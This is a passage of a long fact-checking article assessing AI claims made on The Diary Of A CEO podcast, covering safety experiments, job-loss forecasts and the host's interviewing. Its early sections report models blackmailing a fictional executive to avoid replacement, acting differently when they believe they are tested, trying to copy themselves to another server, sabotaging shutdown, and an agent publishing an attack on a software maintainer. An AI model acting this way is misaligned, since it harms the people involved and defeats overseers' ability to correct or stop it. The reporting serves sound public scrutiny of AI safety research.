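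Anthropic published the experiment in June 2025, after running the scenario many times with each model. Its Claude Opus 4 and a version of Google's Gemini chose blackmail in 96% of runs, and a DeepSeek model did so in 79%. Harris therefore had the range right. He also thought xAI's model "might have" reached 96%, but its rate was 80%.

His claim that all the models chose blackmail was a bigger mistake. Anthropic tested sixteen models, and the range he gave comes from the five featured in its main results. Some of the others rarely chose blackmail, and one of OpenAI's smaller models almost never did.

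Harris said that the company was fictional, but not how carefully the researchers had arranged the situation. They wrote the emails so that the model would learn about the affair and the plan to replace it at about the same time. The man having the affair was also the one planning to shut the model down that afternoon. The researchers deliberately left the model few ways to stop him other than blackmail. Anthropic said it had not seen this behaviour in real use.

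The 96% is therefore a bit like a crash test result, which shows what happens to passengers in a crash but not how often people crash. Anthropic showed that models would choose blackmail under severe pressure without anyone telling them to, but it didn't measure how likely an office assistant is to blackmail its boss.

One objection is that the models recognised an obvious fiction and played along. Anthropic tested this by asking Claude to state whether it was in a test. Claude chose blackmail in 55% of the runs where it said the situation was real, but in only 7% of those where it said it was a test. This counts against the objection, though a model's statements about what it believes aren't fully reliable. It also supports another of Harris's claims, that some models change their behaviour when they notice they are being tested, which would make good results in safety tests less reassuring.

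Three weeks later, Bengio described experiments of this kind more accurately on The Diary Of A CEO. He gave no percentages and made clear that researchers had set up the situation. He said they "plant" false information where the AI will find it, such as emails about a new version that will replace it. Depending on the circumstances, he said, the AI might then try to blackmail the engineer responsible.

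He was less careful when he said researchers can read the AI's thoughts. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and in these tests some wrote about their plans. But this text can leave out things that influenced the decision, so it is useful but incomplete evidence of what a model is doing.

An incident in February 2026 made the worry less hypothetical. A volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, free software for drawing graphs, reported that an AI agent had published an article attacking his character after he rejected its code. The agent's owner was anonymous, so outsiders couldn't be sure how much the owner had directed it. An insulting article is much less serious than blackmail, but the target was a real person, and no researcher had set up the situation as a test.

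### Copying itself and resisting shutdown

Harris also said that if you tell an AI model that you will replace it, "it will copy its own code" and try to preserve itself on another computer. The word "will" is too strong. In December 2024 Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests AI systems for deception, reported an experiment in which several models found a note about their replacement and had access to another server. In most versions, the researchers had told the model to pursue its goal at all costs. Some models, including one of Anthropic's and OpenAI's o1, then tried to copy themselves to that server. OpenAI reported that o1 did so about 2% of the time.

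The files were dummies, so no model escaped. A real attempt would also be harder than Harris's description suggests, because code is a small part of a model. Gawdat told The Diary Of A CEO in 2023 that the code of a GPT model is only about 2,000 lines long. The model would have to copy its weights too, and a trillion of them would fill at least a terabyte or so. It would then need expensive computers to run on. Security staff would have a reasonable chance of noticing if they were watching for such an attempt.

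The best-known shutdown test came from Palisade Research, an American non-profit, in 2025. Its researchers gave models a series of maths problems, warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished, and told them to allow it. OpenAI's o3 still sabotaged the shutdown in 7 out of 100 runs, while the Anthropic and Google models tested obeyed. Without the instruction to allow the shutdown, o3 prevented it in most runs.

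Bengio told The Diary Of A CEO that AI systems "don't want to be shut down", and that they pick up a drive for self-preservation by imitating human writing. Imitation could be part of the explanation, but so could instrumental convergence. Developers reward these models for solving problems, so a model might disable a shutdown just as it would fix a typo in its code, because either would stop it from finishing the task.

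Bengio also said he was coming round to calling something alive if it works to preserve itself despite obstacles. By that definition, a program that blocks a shutdown to finish a calculation might be alive. Describing what the systems do is safer than describing what they want, since a system that blocks a shutdown is a problem whatever the reason.

He added that people can shut these systems down for now. Harris drew a much stronger conclusion, telling Bartlett they had "just established" that all current AI is uncontrollable. The tests don't establish that, because most models obeyed most of the time in the shutdown and copying experiments. But they show that developers can't rely on obedience, and a failure rate of a few per cent is serious in a system that millions of people use.

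### How much code AI writes

Harris told The Diary Of A CEO in November 2025 that AI was writing 70 to 90% of the code at AI labs. Anthropic had said roughly the same about its own staff, but Google had reported a much lower share, so Harris was wrong to apply the range to the whole industry.

AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies, so his claim looks more accurate a year later than when he made it. He offered it as a sign of how powerful AI programmers were becoming, but the share of code they write is an imperfect measure of their ability, because engineers still have to decide what a program should do and whether it works, and an AI system can produce a thousand lines where a person would have written fifty.

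### Did Yampolskiy coin "AI safety"?

The producers of The Diary Of A CEO wrote in their September 2025 episode notes that Yampolskiy coined the term "AI safety" in 2010. They repeated the claim unchanged when they released a clip from the show in May 2026.

The claim goes back to Yampolskiy's own paper, *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (2016). It dates the phrase "Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering", and its short form "AI Safety", to 2010, and says he presented his ideas at an academic conference in 2011. But the paper accepts that somebody may have used the phrase informally before him, and a footnote mentions a 1995 engineering journal article with "Safe AI" in its title. It makes the narrower claim that, to the best of its authors' knowledge, Yampolskiy was the first to use the term in a peer-reviewed publication and made it popular.

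The Lifeboat Foundation gave him an award in 2025, and its citation, *2025 Guardian Award Winner coined the term "AI safety"* (2025), credits the 2011 conference paper instead. The two dates are compatible, since he could have thought of the phrase a year before he published it. The claim is plausible, though nobody can prove that a two-word phrase had never appeared before.

Yampolskiy didn't found the field, though listeners could easily take the claim that he named it to mean that he did. Researchers were already working on the subject under other names, mainly "machine ethics" and "Friendly AI". *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of research into AI as a threat to human survival, dates the start of formal work to the 2000s and concentrates on Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Naming a field also doesn't make someone's forecasts more reliable, and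 Yampolskiy's long record of research is a better reason to listen to him.

### Gawdat's numbers and the yellow ball

In 2023 Gawdat said on The Diary of a CEO that ChatGPT had a simulated IQ of 155, compared with 160 for Einstein and about 210 for the cleverest person alive. He also said that GPT-4 was ten times smarter than GPT-3.5, and that another improvement of that size would produce an IQ of 1,600.

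The 155 probably came from Eka Roivainen, a Finnish psychologist who gave ChatGPT the verbal parts of a standard adult IQ test in early 2023. The result was real, but it covered only part of the test. Roivainen also found that ChatGPT couldn't work out the first name of the father of Sebastian's children. In people, a very large vocabulary usually goes with strong reasoning, which is why psychologists include vocabulary in IQ tests. A system trained on much of the internet can have the vocabulary without the reasoning. There is no record that Einstein ever took an IQ test, so his 160 is a guess.

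Gawdat's numbers also don't fit together. If the version with an IQ of 155 was GPT-3.5, then GPT-4 already had an IQ of 1,550. If it was GPT-4, then GPT-3.5 had an IQ of about 15, which is implausible for a model that could write a decent essay. OpenAI gave a more useful comparison when it released GPT-4, reporting that GPT-3.5 scored around the bottom tenth of candidates on a simulated bar exam and GPT-4 around the top tenth. That was a remarkable improvement, but exam rankings can't show how many times more intelligent one model is than another.

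In the same conversation, Gawdat said ChatGPT could only recombine what people had already written, but AI would very soon discover things nobody knew. AI systems have since proved theorems that no mathematician had managed to prove, so he was right about where AI was heading, even though his measurements were poor.

Part of Gawdat's story about the robot arms at Google can be checked. In 2016 Google researchers published a similar experiment, in which up to 14 arms made more than 800,000 attempts to pick up objects over about two months and learned from the results. The arms pooled their experience, so they could plausibly all have improved at once. But the published improvement was gradual, and the trained system still failed in nearly a fifth of attempts. Gawdat's claim that the arms went from picking up one yellow ball on Friday to picking up every yellow ball on Monday rests only on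 his memory.

He then said that you "suddenly realize there is a sentience to them", because nobody had told the machines how to pick up the ball. The engineers hadn't programmed each movement, but they had chosen the task and given the arms a way to tell success from failure. Learning a skill this way isn't evidence of feelings. A spam filter also learns to recognise junk mail without anyone writing out the rules, and few people think it is sentient.

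In the *Diary of a CEO* episode *The Next 15 Years Will Be Hell Before We Get To Heaven!* (2025), Gawdat also said that the current US arsenal had cost $24 to 26 trillion to build. He said openly that the figure came from a deep search with "my AI Trixie", but gave listeners no document to look up.

They could do a rough check using his other figures, though. He said weapons lose their value over 10 to 30 years and that the United States spends a trillion dollars a year on war. An arsenal worth $25 trillion, built up over 30 years, would have cost more than $800 billion a year. That would leave less than a fifth of today's budget for wages, fuel, maintenance and everything else, and past budgets were much smaller. The $25 trillion figure is probably several times too high.

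Gawdat's trillion dollars is about right for the whole American military budget. His figure of $2.71 trillion for world spending in 2024 is also about right, although he described it as money spent "on war" and it includes the cost of armies that weren't fighting. He used the arsenal figure to argue that many wars are fought to use up old weapons so that the industry can sell new ones. Such a serious accusation needs better evidence than an AI search that nobody else can see.

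### What AI leaders say in private

Some of the most alarming claims on the show were second-hand. Bartlett told Hinton a story he had heard from a billionaire friend, about the head of an AI company who doesn't care about the harm. In November, he told Harris that what he hears is usually "one step removed", and described company leaders who think the chance of disaster is well above 5% but feel trapped in a race.

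A man who doesn't care would need a different kind of persuasion from one who feels trapped. Bartlett may have been talking about different people, but he named none of them, so listeners couldn't tell and the executives couldn't reply.

Harris read out a friend's account of interviews with people at the top of AI companies. According to the friend, they think digital life will inevitably replace biological life and that this is a good thing. They also feel that "they'll die either way", so they would rather start the fire and see what happens. This is the friend's summary of conversations with several people, and the executives may not have used any of these words. Bartlett said the account gave him goosebumps and perfectly described the private conversations he had heard about.

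Bartlett's agreement makes the story somewhat more credible, because he and Harris know different people. It would have been stronger evidence if Bartlett had given his own version first. On The Diary Of A CEO, Harris told his story and then asked whether it matched what Bartlett had heard. Hearing another version first makes it easy to remember a similarity and forget a difference. The same thing happened with the story about the co-founder who would accept a 20% chance of everyone dying. A journalist might start from stories like these, but would normally look for a witness and ask the executive for a response before publishing them.

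Part of what the two men described has better evidence. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the 2023 public statement on extinction, so their concern was no secret. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said in 2015 that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, but that there would be great companies in the meantime. Hinton mentioned a similar remark on The Diary Of A CEO and admitted that he wasn't quoting it exactly. The public record supports the claim that AI leaders have taken the danger seriously, but it doesn't show that they are indifferent to it or secretly welcome the end of humanity.

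Surveys also give a better idea of what people in the field believe, because they cover far more people. Bengio told The Diary Of A CEO that in many polls, machine learning researchers put the chance of catastrophe at around 10%. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, the typical answer was 5 or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. Bengio's figure was accurate, though at the top of that range. The questions covered a permanent and severe loss of human power as well as extinction. Researchers who worry about AI may have been more likely to respond, and the survey isn't evidence of what any particular chief executive thinks.

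Hinton was more careful than Bartlett or Harris about what he knew. Bartlett asked him why Ilya Sutskever, Hinton's former student, had left OpenAI. Hinton said he thought it was over safety, but he was judging from Sutskever's character and had "no inside information", because Sutskever never talks about OpenAI when they have lunch. Bartlett found the departure haunting and suggested that Sutskever must know something others don't.

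Hinton said he was fairly sure that OpenAI had promised a significant fraction of its computing power to safety research and then reduced it. This is broadly right. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new safety team led by Sutskever and Jan Leike. Both men left in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team. Former employees told reporters that the team had never received the promised share, and Leike wrote publicly that it had struggled to get enough computing power for its research.

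## How have the predictions about jobs and dates held up?

The guests' forecasts about AI's abilities have held up much better than their forecasts about employment. People easily confuse the two because they expect a machine that can do someone's work to take their job. In June 2025, Bartlett told Hinton on The Diary Of A CEO that he had asked an AI agent to order drinks to the studio. The agent found a delivery service, entered his address and card details, and added a tip. A man delivered the drinks five minutes later. The agent had done an assistant's task, but the order also gave a delivery driver some work.

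### The forecasts and their deadlines

The table scores the main dated forecasts as of December 2026. "On course" means progress so far is roughly what the forecast requires, and "off course" means change would have to be far faster than it has been. Some of the wording comes from the producers' titles and descriptions, and the guest may have said something milder.

| Who and when | Forecast | Due | Score |
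|---|---|---|---|
| Gawdat, June 2023 | A world redefined by AI: "We're talking 2025, 2026" | 2026 | Too vague to score |
| The producers, June 2023 | AI "will have radically changed the world by 2025" | 2025 | Too vague to score |
| Gawdat, June 2023 | ChatGPT-5 "could be within a few months" | Around the end of 2023 | Missed |
| Gawdat, June 2023 | Bartlett will interview an AI "within the next two years" | June 2025 | Apparently missed |
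| Gawdat, June 2023 | Mass job losses: "It may take a year. It may take seven" | 2024 to 2030 | Too vague to score |
| Hinton, June 2025 | Superintelligence: "My guess is between 10 and 20 years" | 2035 to 2045 | On course |
| The producers, on Gawdat, August 2025 | A "15-year dystopia" | 2040 | Too vague to score |
| Yampolskiy, September 2025 | AGI by 2027 | 2027 | On course |
| Yampolskiy, September 2025 | 99% unemployment by 2030 | 2030 | Off course |
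| Harris, November 2025 | Most of the industry expects AGI in two to ten years | 2027 to 2035 | On course |
| The producers, on Harris and Bengio, late 2025 | "We Have 2 Years Before Everything Changes" | Late 2027 | Too vague to score |
| The producers, on Bengio, December 2025 | "These Jobs Won't Exist in 24 Months!" | December 2027 | Too vague to score |
| The producers, on Gawdat, June 2026 | AGI "has already arrived" | June 2026 | Too vague to score |
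| The producers, on Gawdat, June 2026 | "30% of jobs will disappear by 2027" | 2027 | Off course |
| Kokotajlo, July 2026 | Superintelligence could arrive before the end of the decade | 2029 | On course |

Gawdat's 2023 forecast of a redefined world is hard to score because he gave no test for it. By 2025 AI had changed how many students did their homework and how many programmers worked, but most people still had the same kind of job and commuted the same way. Someone could reasonably call that a radical change or a modest one. The producers of The Diary Of A CEO repeated the forecast in their description of the interview, but their version also lacks a test and leaves out the year 2026.

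Gawdat also made smaller predictions that are easier to check. He said on The Diary Of A CEO that ChatGPT-5 could be a few months away, but OpenAI released GPT-5 more than two years later, in August 2025. He also offered to bet that Bartlett would be interviewing an AI within two years, but the guests in the show's main AI interviews have all been human.

In the same interview, Gawdat said he had also moved his long-range forecast of the pivotal year from 2055 to 2037. He said that he and Bartlett might be on a remote island by then, either to hide from the machines or because nobody needed podcasters any more. Revising the forecast was sensible because AI had just improved very quickly, but a change of 18 years suggests that neither date was precise.

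The producers of The Diary Of A CEO presented his 2026 interview with conflicting dates and job-loss figures. The title gave viewers three years "before this hits", which points to 2029. The description opened with the claim that AGI had already arrived and that 30% of jobs would disappear by 2027. One chapter heading is about how losing 10 to 15% of jobs would reshape society, and another is about the symptoms of AGI by 2030. The difference in job losses matters because losing 10% of jobs would be a severe recession, while losing 30% would be worse than the Great Depression.

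"By 2027" is also ambiguous. It could mean before 2027 starts, which is less than a month away, or by the end of that year, which gives employers a little over twelve months to cut almost a third of all jobs. Roughly 160 million people work in the United States, so that would mean nearly 50 million jobs there. For comparison, American employers cut about 20 million jobs in April 2020, the worst month of the pandemic.

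Bengio's own words fit poorly with the producers' 24-month timeline. Fortune quotes him as telling Bartlett that jobs done "behind a keyboard" will go first and that "it's just a matter of time" unless researchers hit a scientific wall. He added that companies take years to build AI into their work. If he is right about that, few occupations could vanish within two years.

Angelo (2026), *AI could trigger a global jobs market collapse by 2027*, reports a warning from Harris under a headline that adds the words "if left unchecked". A conditional warning is reasonable for a campaigner, since the aim is to prevent the outcome, but its accuracy is very hard to judge. If the job market doesn't collapse, Harris could say that efforts to check AI had worked, and critics could say that the collapse was never going to happen.

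### What AI can do now

AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They work alone or in large teams, and they do a growing share of the research at the companies that build them. They have also solved mathematical problems that people had worked on for decades. In November 2025 Harris told The Diary Of A CEO that Claude 4.5 could program for 30 hours without interruption, which he gave as a sign of how fast AI was advancing. But how long a system runs is a poor guide to how long a person would need for the same work. A better measure is the length of the tasks agents can complete, counted in the time a person would take, and it has kept growing.

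Yampolskiy's date for AGI counts as on course. He based it partly on prediction markets and on what the heads of AI companies were saying, and Harris based his range on conversations with people at those companies. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both were passing on the expectations of the same small industry. Still, those expectations have been more accurate about the technology than the view that progress was about to stall.

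Whether AGI arrives in 2027 depends on how it is defined. Harris told Bartlett that AGI means AI that can do all the mental work in any paid job. Today's systems don't meet that standard. Gawdat's claim that AGI is already here is much easier to defend under a looser definition, such as AI that can match a competent professional on most well-defined intellectual tasks.

Harris also described AI jaggedness, a term he credited to Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board. He meant that the same system can win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad and then make a mistake no person would make. This matters a great deal for employment, because an employer who wants to replace a person has to consider the machine's worst work as well as its best. An accountant who was brilliant at tax law but invented one client in fifty would not keep the job.

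Hinton's forecast has the longest deadline, and he hedged it heavily. If superintelligence arrived in 2030, his best guess would be wrong, but he did not rule out that date. Current systems are improving quickly but are not yet superintelligent, so his guess remains plausible.

Hinton was less definite about Bartlett's own job. He thought Bartlett was probably better than GPT-4 at interviewing chief executives. He said a model trained on every available interviewer, and on Bartlett especially, would get quite good at it, though probably not as good as Bartlett "for a while".

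### Hinton's niece and the arithmetic of jobs

The best example on the show of how automation affects employment is Hinton's niece, who now answers a letter of complaint in five minutes instead of 25. If she and her colleagues each spend 2,000 minutes a week on letters, or just over 33 hours, each can now answer 400 a week instead of 80. The number of clerks the service needs then depends on how many letters arrive.

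| Letters a week | Minutes per letter | Clerks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | 25 | 10 |
| 800 | 5 | 2 |
| 1,600 | 5 | 4 |
| 4,000 | 5 | 10 |
| 6,000 | 5 | 15 |

If the number of letters stays the same, the service needs a fifth of its staff, as Hinton said. If the number rises fivefold, no jobs are lost, and if it rises further, the service has to hire. In general, the number of workers needed is proportional to demand divided by how much each worker can do.

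Hinton thought most jobs were more like answering complaint letters than like healthcare, in that demand for the work would not grow as AI made it faster. He is probably right that no health service wants more complaints, but it may get more because patients have chatbots too. Someone who would never have spent an evening writing to a hospital can now do it in two minutes.

The calculation also assumes that the clerks only answer letters. Suppose letters take up 60% of their time, and the rest goes on phoning wards, checking records and calming people down. If AI cuts the 60% to 12% but leaves the other 40% unchanged, the same work takes 52% of the original hours. The employer then needs just over five of the ten clerks, rather than two. The parts of a job that AI can't do limit how many people an employer can replace, even if AI does everything else almost instantly.

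Hinton has made this kind of mistake himself. In 2016 he said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would be better than them within five years. AI did become very good at reading scans, but hospitals still need radiologists, and demand for them has grown. Radiologists also talk to other doctors, decide which scans to order, and take responsibility for the result. Hinton later said that he had spoken too broadly and was thinking only about analysing images.

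An employer who needs fewer people may also take a long time to reduce staff. If a tenth of the clerks leave every year and the manager doesn't replace them, going from ten clerks to two takes about 15 years. Nobody is fired, so official figures may show very few redundancies. The people who would have applied for those jobs lose out instead, so the effects of AI should appear in the hiring of young workers before they appear in total unemployment.

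### What has happened to employment

Total unemployment has risen in the United States and Britain since Gawdat's first warning, but neither country has seen anything close to a 30% loss of jobs. The American rate was 3.7% in May 2023, just before the warning, and 4.3% in January 2026. The British rate rose from about 4% in the spring of 2023 to 5.2% at the end of 2025. AI is only one possible cause of these increases. In Britain, for example, employers' payroll taxes and the minimum wage both went up in April 2025.

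The unemployment rate can understate the harm to workers because it counts only people who are looking for work. A graduate who gives up the search and goes back to university isn't counted, and neither is a 60-year-old translator who retires early. Economists therefore also look at which occupations are growing and whom employers are hiring.

Harris told Bartlett that Erik Brynjolfsson's group at Stanford had used payroll data to show a 13% job loss among young, entry-level college workers in jobs exposed to AI. In August 2025, Brynjolfsson and his colleagues did report a 13% fall, using records from ADP, a large American payroll company. But their figure covered all workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, whether or not they had been to college, and it was a decline relative to other jobs. If employment fell by 6% in exposed jobs and grew by 8% in other jobs, for instance,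 the relative decline would be about 13%.

The details of the study make AI a plausible cause. Older workers in the same occupations kept their jobs, as we would expect if AI can replace book learning more easily than experience. The falls were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do the work for them, with little sign of a fall where people use it as an aid. The researchers also compared workers within the same company, which should remove the effect of a particular employer having a bad year.

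The effects of timing are harder to remove. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, when American interest rates were rising fast and technology companies were starting to regret how many people they had hired during the pandemic. Both would have hurt junior programmers in particular, so some of the decline may come from an ordinary downturn in the technology industry that happened to start at the same time.

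Other researchers have found a similar split between new and established workers. In 2025 Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Hosseini of Harvard found that companies that adopted generative AI cut junior employment compared with companies that didn't, mainly by hiring fewer people. In March 2026 Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, two economists at Anthropic, found no systematic rise in unemployment among the workers most exposed to AI, but tentative signs that fewer young people were being hired into those occupations. As an AI company, Anthropic has an interest in the subject, though the finding about young workers is not favorable to it.

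Harris pointed out that law firms may not want to hire new graduates if AI does a junior lawyer's work better, even though senior lawyers start as junior ones. Each firm saves money by leaving the training to its competitors, but if they all do this, the profession eventually runs short of experienced people. Hinton's prediction that paralegals won't be needed "for very long" has no date, so it can't be scored, but he would expect to see the first effects in this part of the job market.

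AI's effects on jobs have been small across whole economies. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and found almost no effect of chatbots on pay or hours two years after ChatGPT's release. In October 2025, researchers at Yale and the Brookings Institution reported that the mix of American occupations was not changing much faster than it had when computers and the internet arrived. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries for a paper released in February 2026. More than 80% said AI had not affected employment at their company over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to cut employment by 0.7% over the next three.

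The executives could be wrong, since managers are not especially good at predicting technology, and they answered before the current agents existed. The Danish and American data are even older. They show that the chatbots of 2023 to 2025 did not cause mass unemployment, but they don't show how agents that finish a day's work on their own will affect employment once companies have reorganised around them.

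Company announcements are a less reliable guide. Fortune (2025) supported Gawdat's forecast of job losses over the next five to 15 years by reporting that Duolingo, Workday and Klarna had laid off many workers or stopped hiring humans altogether. But three months before that article, Klarna had said it would recruit people for customer service again because relying on AI had lowered the quality. Executives also impress investors more by blaming layoffs on AI than by admitting they hired too many people.

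### What 99% unemployment would require

Yampolskiy told Bartlett that 10% unemployment would be scary, but that he was talking about 99%. He expected AI to automate everything people do on a computer, and humanoid robots to follow about five years later. Many news outlets later repeated the claim.

In the United States, 99% unemployment would leave about 1.6 million people in work. The country has around 3 million nurses, so roughly half of them would lose their jobs even if every other occupation disappeared. To reach that point by the end of 2030, the economy would have to lose more than 3 million jobs a month, starting now. That is equivalent to repeating the job losses of April 2020 every six months, without the recovery that followed them.

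The official unemployment rate could never get that high, because most people would stop looking for work long before then, so Yampolskiy presumably meant that almost nobody would have a job. That would require several things to happen.

Robots would have to become cheap, capable and extremely common. Farming alone employs nearly 900 million people worldwide, and construction, cleaning, cooking and care employ hundreds of millions more. Factories installed about 540,000 industrial robots in 2024. If installations doubled every year, the world would add about 68 million robots by the end of 2030. Each could replace several people by working day and night, but there still wouldn't be nearly enough. Bartlett was struck by Elon Musk's talk of 10 billion humanoid robots, but he also told Harris that Musk's new pay package rewards him for delivering far fewer, a number Bartlett thought was one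 million.

Employers would have to adopt the technology almost immediately. A software company can start using a new model the day it comes out, but a hospital has to test it, connect it to old records and train its staff. A restaurant owner who bought an oven last year may not be able to afford a robot cook this year. Harris argued that competition would speed up adoption, because Walmart would lose business if a rival automated its warehouses and Walmart didn't. That is a good reason to expect adoption eventually, but competition doesn't shorten the time it takes to rebuild a warehouse.

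The law would have to let AI replace people. Most countries require a licensed person to perform surgery, fly passengers or represent a client in court, and legislators are unlikely to abolish all of those rules, or their own jobs, within four years. Bartlett unintentionally gave an example of how such barriers work. In November 2025 he told Harris that, according to Musk, his car would have no steering wheel or pedals within a month or two and he would be able to text while it drove. A year later cars still have steering wheels, and a driver who texts can still be fined, even if the software drives well enough to make texting safe.

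Finally, people would have to find no new work to do, and customers would have to be happy with machines in nearly every service, including those where they now pay extra for a person. If each of these five conditions had an even chance of being met by 2030, and they were independent, the chance of all five being met would be about 3%. They aren't independent, since a superintelligence that arrived in 2027 might design better robots and persuade governments to change the law. But it would still need mines, factories and time to build them.

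A weaker version of Yampolskiy's forecast is easier to defend. AI might be able to do nearly all desk work by 2030, whether or not employers use it for all of that work. The past year's progress is consistent with that. It would be an enormous change, and millions of people could lose their jobs while unemployment stayed far below 99%.

### Would AI do the new jobs too?

Economists have heard predictions of mass unemployment before, and they usually object that the amount of work to be shared between people and machines isn't fixed. When a machine makes something cheaper, customers have money left to spend on other things, which somebody has to provide. Harris described this argument fairly on The Diary Of A CEO, saying that almost everyone used to be a farmer and only about 2% of people are now, but the other 98% are not unemployed.

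Hinton used cash machines as his example of a harmless invention. They automated part of a bank teller's job, so each branch needed fewer tellers and was cheaper to run. Banks therefore opened more branches, and the total number of tellers held up for decades. Then customers began banking on their phones, which automated nearly all of the job and reduced the need for branches, and the number of tellers fell sharply.

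The guests replied that AI is different because it could also do the new jobs. Gawdat told Bartlett that the idea of AI creating new work was "100% crap", though Fortune quotes him as saying the best software developers would stay for a while. Hinton made the same point about routine intellectual work. Farm workers replaced by tractors could move to factories and offices because a tractor can't assemble a radio or answer a phone. General-purpose AI could do other office work too, so an office worker it replaces has no such advantage there.

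This is a strong reply, and pointing to the past doesn't answer it. Economists have a better answer in comparative advantage, the idea that people can gain from trading with someone better than them at everything. Suppose an hour of computing produces either $500 of drug research or $50 of letters, and a clerk produces $20 of letters in an hour. AI is better at writing letters, but while computing is scarce, its owner should use it for drug research and pay the clerk to write.

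The clerk's position depends on computing staying scarce. If it becomes so plentiful that AI can write the same $20 worth of letters for $1, no employer will pay the clerk more than about $1 an hour. Comparative advantage means there will probably always be something useful for people to do, but it doesn't guarantee they can live on the pay. The guests' reply is therefore most convincing if AI becomes both extremely capable and extremely cheap, and its price has been falling quickly.

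This argument doesn't cover jobs where the customer is paying for the person. Harris and Bartlett agreed that work people value for the human relationship would survive. People watch human chess players even though a phone can beat them, and many would want a human priest or therapist. Such work could employ a lot of people, though Gawdat's question about who would pay for the breathwork retreats applies here too.

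The speed of the change may matter more than whether new jobs eventually appear. The move from farming to other work took more than a century, so most of it happened as children chose different jobs from their parents. Harris and Bartlett discussed a race between a worker who is retraining and an AI system that can learn the same job and then run as millions of copies. A 45-year-old accountant who needs three years to qualify for another occupation could finish the course and find that AI had already learned it. That could cause years of hardship even if the economists are right about the long run and unemployment stays far below the figures in the titles.

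## How far does the host test his guests, and who profits from the episodes?

Bartlett mostly asks his guests on AI to explain things, agrees with much of what they tell him, and sometimes adds a frightening story of his own. He raises objections, some of them good, but usually accepts the first answer. He has little financial reason to be tougher, because the show earns money from large audiences and depends on well-known guests agreeing to come on.

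### What Bartlett asks

The table gives a rough count for all of Hinton's interview and for the first 20 times Bartlett speaks in Harris's, a span of about 24 minutes. Some remarks fit more than one row, and the Hinton transcript attributes a few lines to the wrong speaker.

| What Bartlett does | Hinton, whole interview | Harris, first 20 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for information or introduces a topic | Most turns | 10 |
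| Agrees or builds on the point | Often | 8 |
| Adds an alarming story or scenario | About 6 | 2 |
| Raises an objection | About 10 | None |
| Asks for a published source | None | None |

The count for Harris is a little unfair to Bartlett, since a host has to let a guest set out an argument before attacking it. Later in that interview, Bartlett did question Harris's optimism about treaties, citing climate change.

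When Bartlett interviewed Hinton on The Diary Of A CEO, he attributed most of his objections to other people. "People say that it will create new jobs, though, so we'll be fine," he said. Hinton replied that AI could do the new jobs as well. Bartlett then raised the saying that a person using AI will take your job, and Hinton gave the example of his niece and her complaint letters. Hinton had only worked out that her employer would need fewer people, but Bartlett didn't ask the obvious next question, whether it had cut any staff. He instead suggested that machines had once replaced muscles and were now replacing brains, and Hinton agreed.

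Bartlett pressed Hinton hardest on competition between countries. When Hinton mentioned an American advertisement claiming that regulation would hurt the country in its race with China, Bartlett called the argument plausible and said founders and investors would leave any country that "kneecapped" itself. Hinton accepted that regulation would put a country at a disadvantage, but said it had to decide whether it wanted to compete by harming its own society. He also objected to the word "kneecapping" because it assumes that regulation is harmful. Bartlett invests in young companies and knows how their founders think, so he could argue their side well, and listeners learned what Hinton was prepared to give up for regulation.

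Bartlett moved on from two of the other objections before Hinton had really answered them. Bartlett pointed out that people had also thought their days were numbered when the atomic bomb arrived, "but we're still here". Hinton said that a bomb is good for only one thing, while AI is so useful that nobody will stop building it. That explains why AI will be hard to stop, but not why this fear is better founded than the last one. Later Bartlett mentioned that many people think they could just turn AI off. Hinton replied that digital copies share what they learn and can be rebuilt after their hardware is destroyed, which only partly answers the objection.

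Bartlett never asked Hinton for a source. After Hinton said that cyberattacks had risen twelvefold, Bartlett asked him what phishing was. Many listeners needed that explanation, but he could also have asked where the number came from. Hinton readily admits what he doesn't know, so he would probably have given a useful answer.

Bartlett came closer to testing Harris, who had just described what people at the top of the AI industry believe. "And you have those conversations," Bartlett said on The Diary Of A CEO, apparently checking that Harris had heard this himself. Harris said yes, then mentioned that Hinton and Yampolskiy were saying the same thing. Both had been on the show in the previous six months, so part of the support for Harris's claim came from the show's own guests.

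Short, neutral questions often worked better than objections. When Hinton said that Sam Altman's recent reassurances about AI were probably driven by money, Bartlett asked whether it was money or power, and Hinton revised his answer to a combination of the two. Bartlett also needed only one question to get Hinton's answer about Google, which contradicts the producers' claim that Hinton was silenced.

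### The stories he adds

Some of Bartlett's stories are good evidence. He told Hinton that criminals had copied his voice and mannerisms in advertisements for a cryptocurrency scam. His team spent weeks asking Meta to remove them, but new ones kept appearing, and people who had lost money wrote to him. He had seen this misuse of AI for himself and knew more about it than Hinton did.

Near the end of the same interview, Bartlett told a weaker story, about the head of a well-known company who had sent him private messages. The company had shrunk from just over 7,000 employees to about 5,000 by the previous year and then to 3,600, and expected to have 3,000 by the end of the summer. Bartlett said this was because AI agents could now handle 80% of customer service inquiries. But about 2,000 of the jobs had gone by the previous year, when agents were much less capable, so there may have been other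 causes. Listeners couldn't look for them because Bartlett didn't name the company. Hinton couldn't check the story either, and simply concluded that job losses were already happening.

Bartlett's researchers prepare him for the interviews. They found the slide deck about distraction that Harris had circulated inside Google in 2013, and Bartlett brought a printed copy. He could also take Hinton through a family tree that includes George Boole, whose logic underlies modern computing. This research helps him get guests to talk about their lives, but there is much less sign that anybody checks what they plan to say about AI.

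The producers now publish supporting material for at least some health interviews. The description of a 2025 episode of The Diary Of A CEO with Sarah Wakeman, an addiction doctor, links to a document labelled as independent research and further reading. The description of Harris's episode links to a diary, a set of conversation cards and three sponsors, but no research document. The producers could have given the source of the cyberattack figure in Hinton's episode on a page of references, without interrupting the conversation.

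### The BBC investigation

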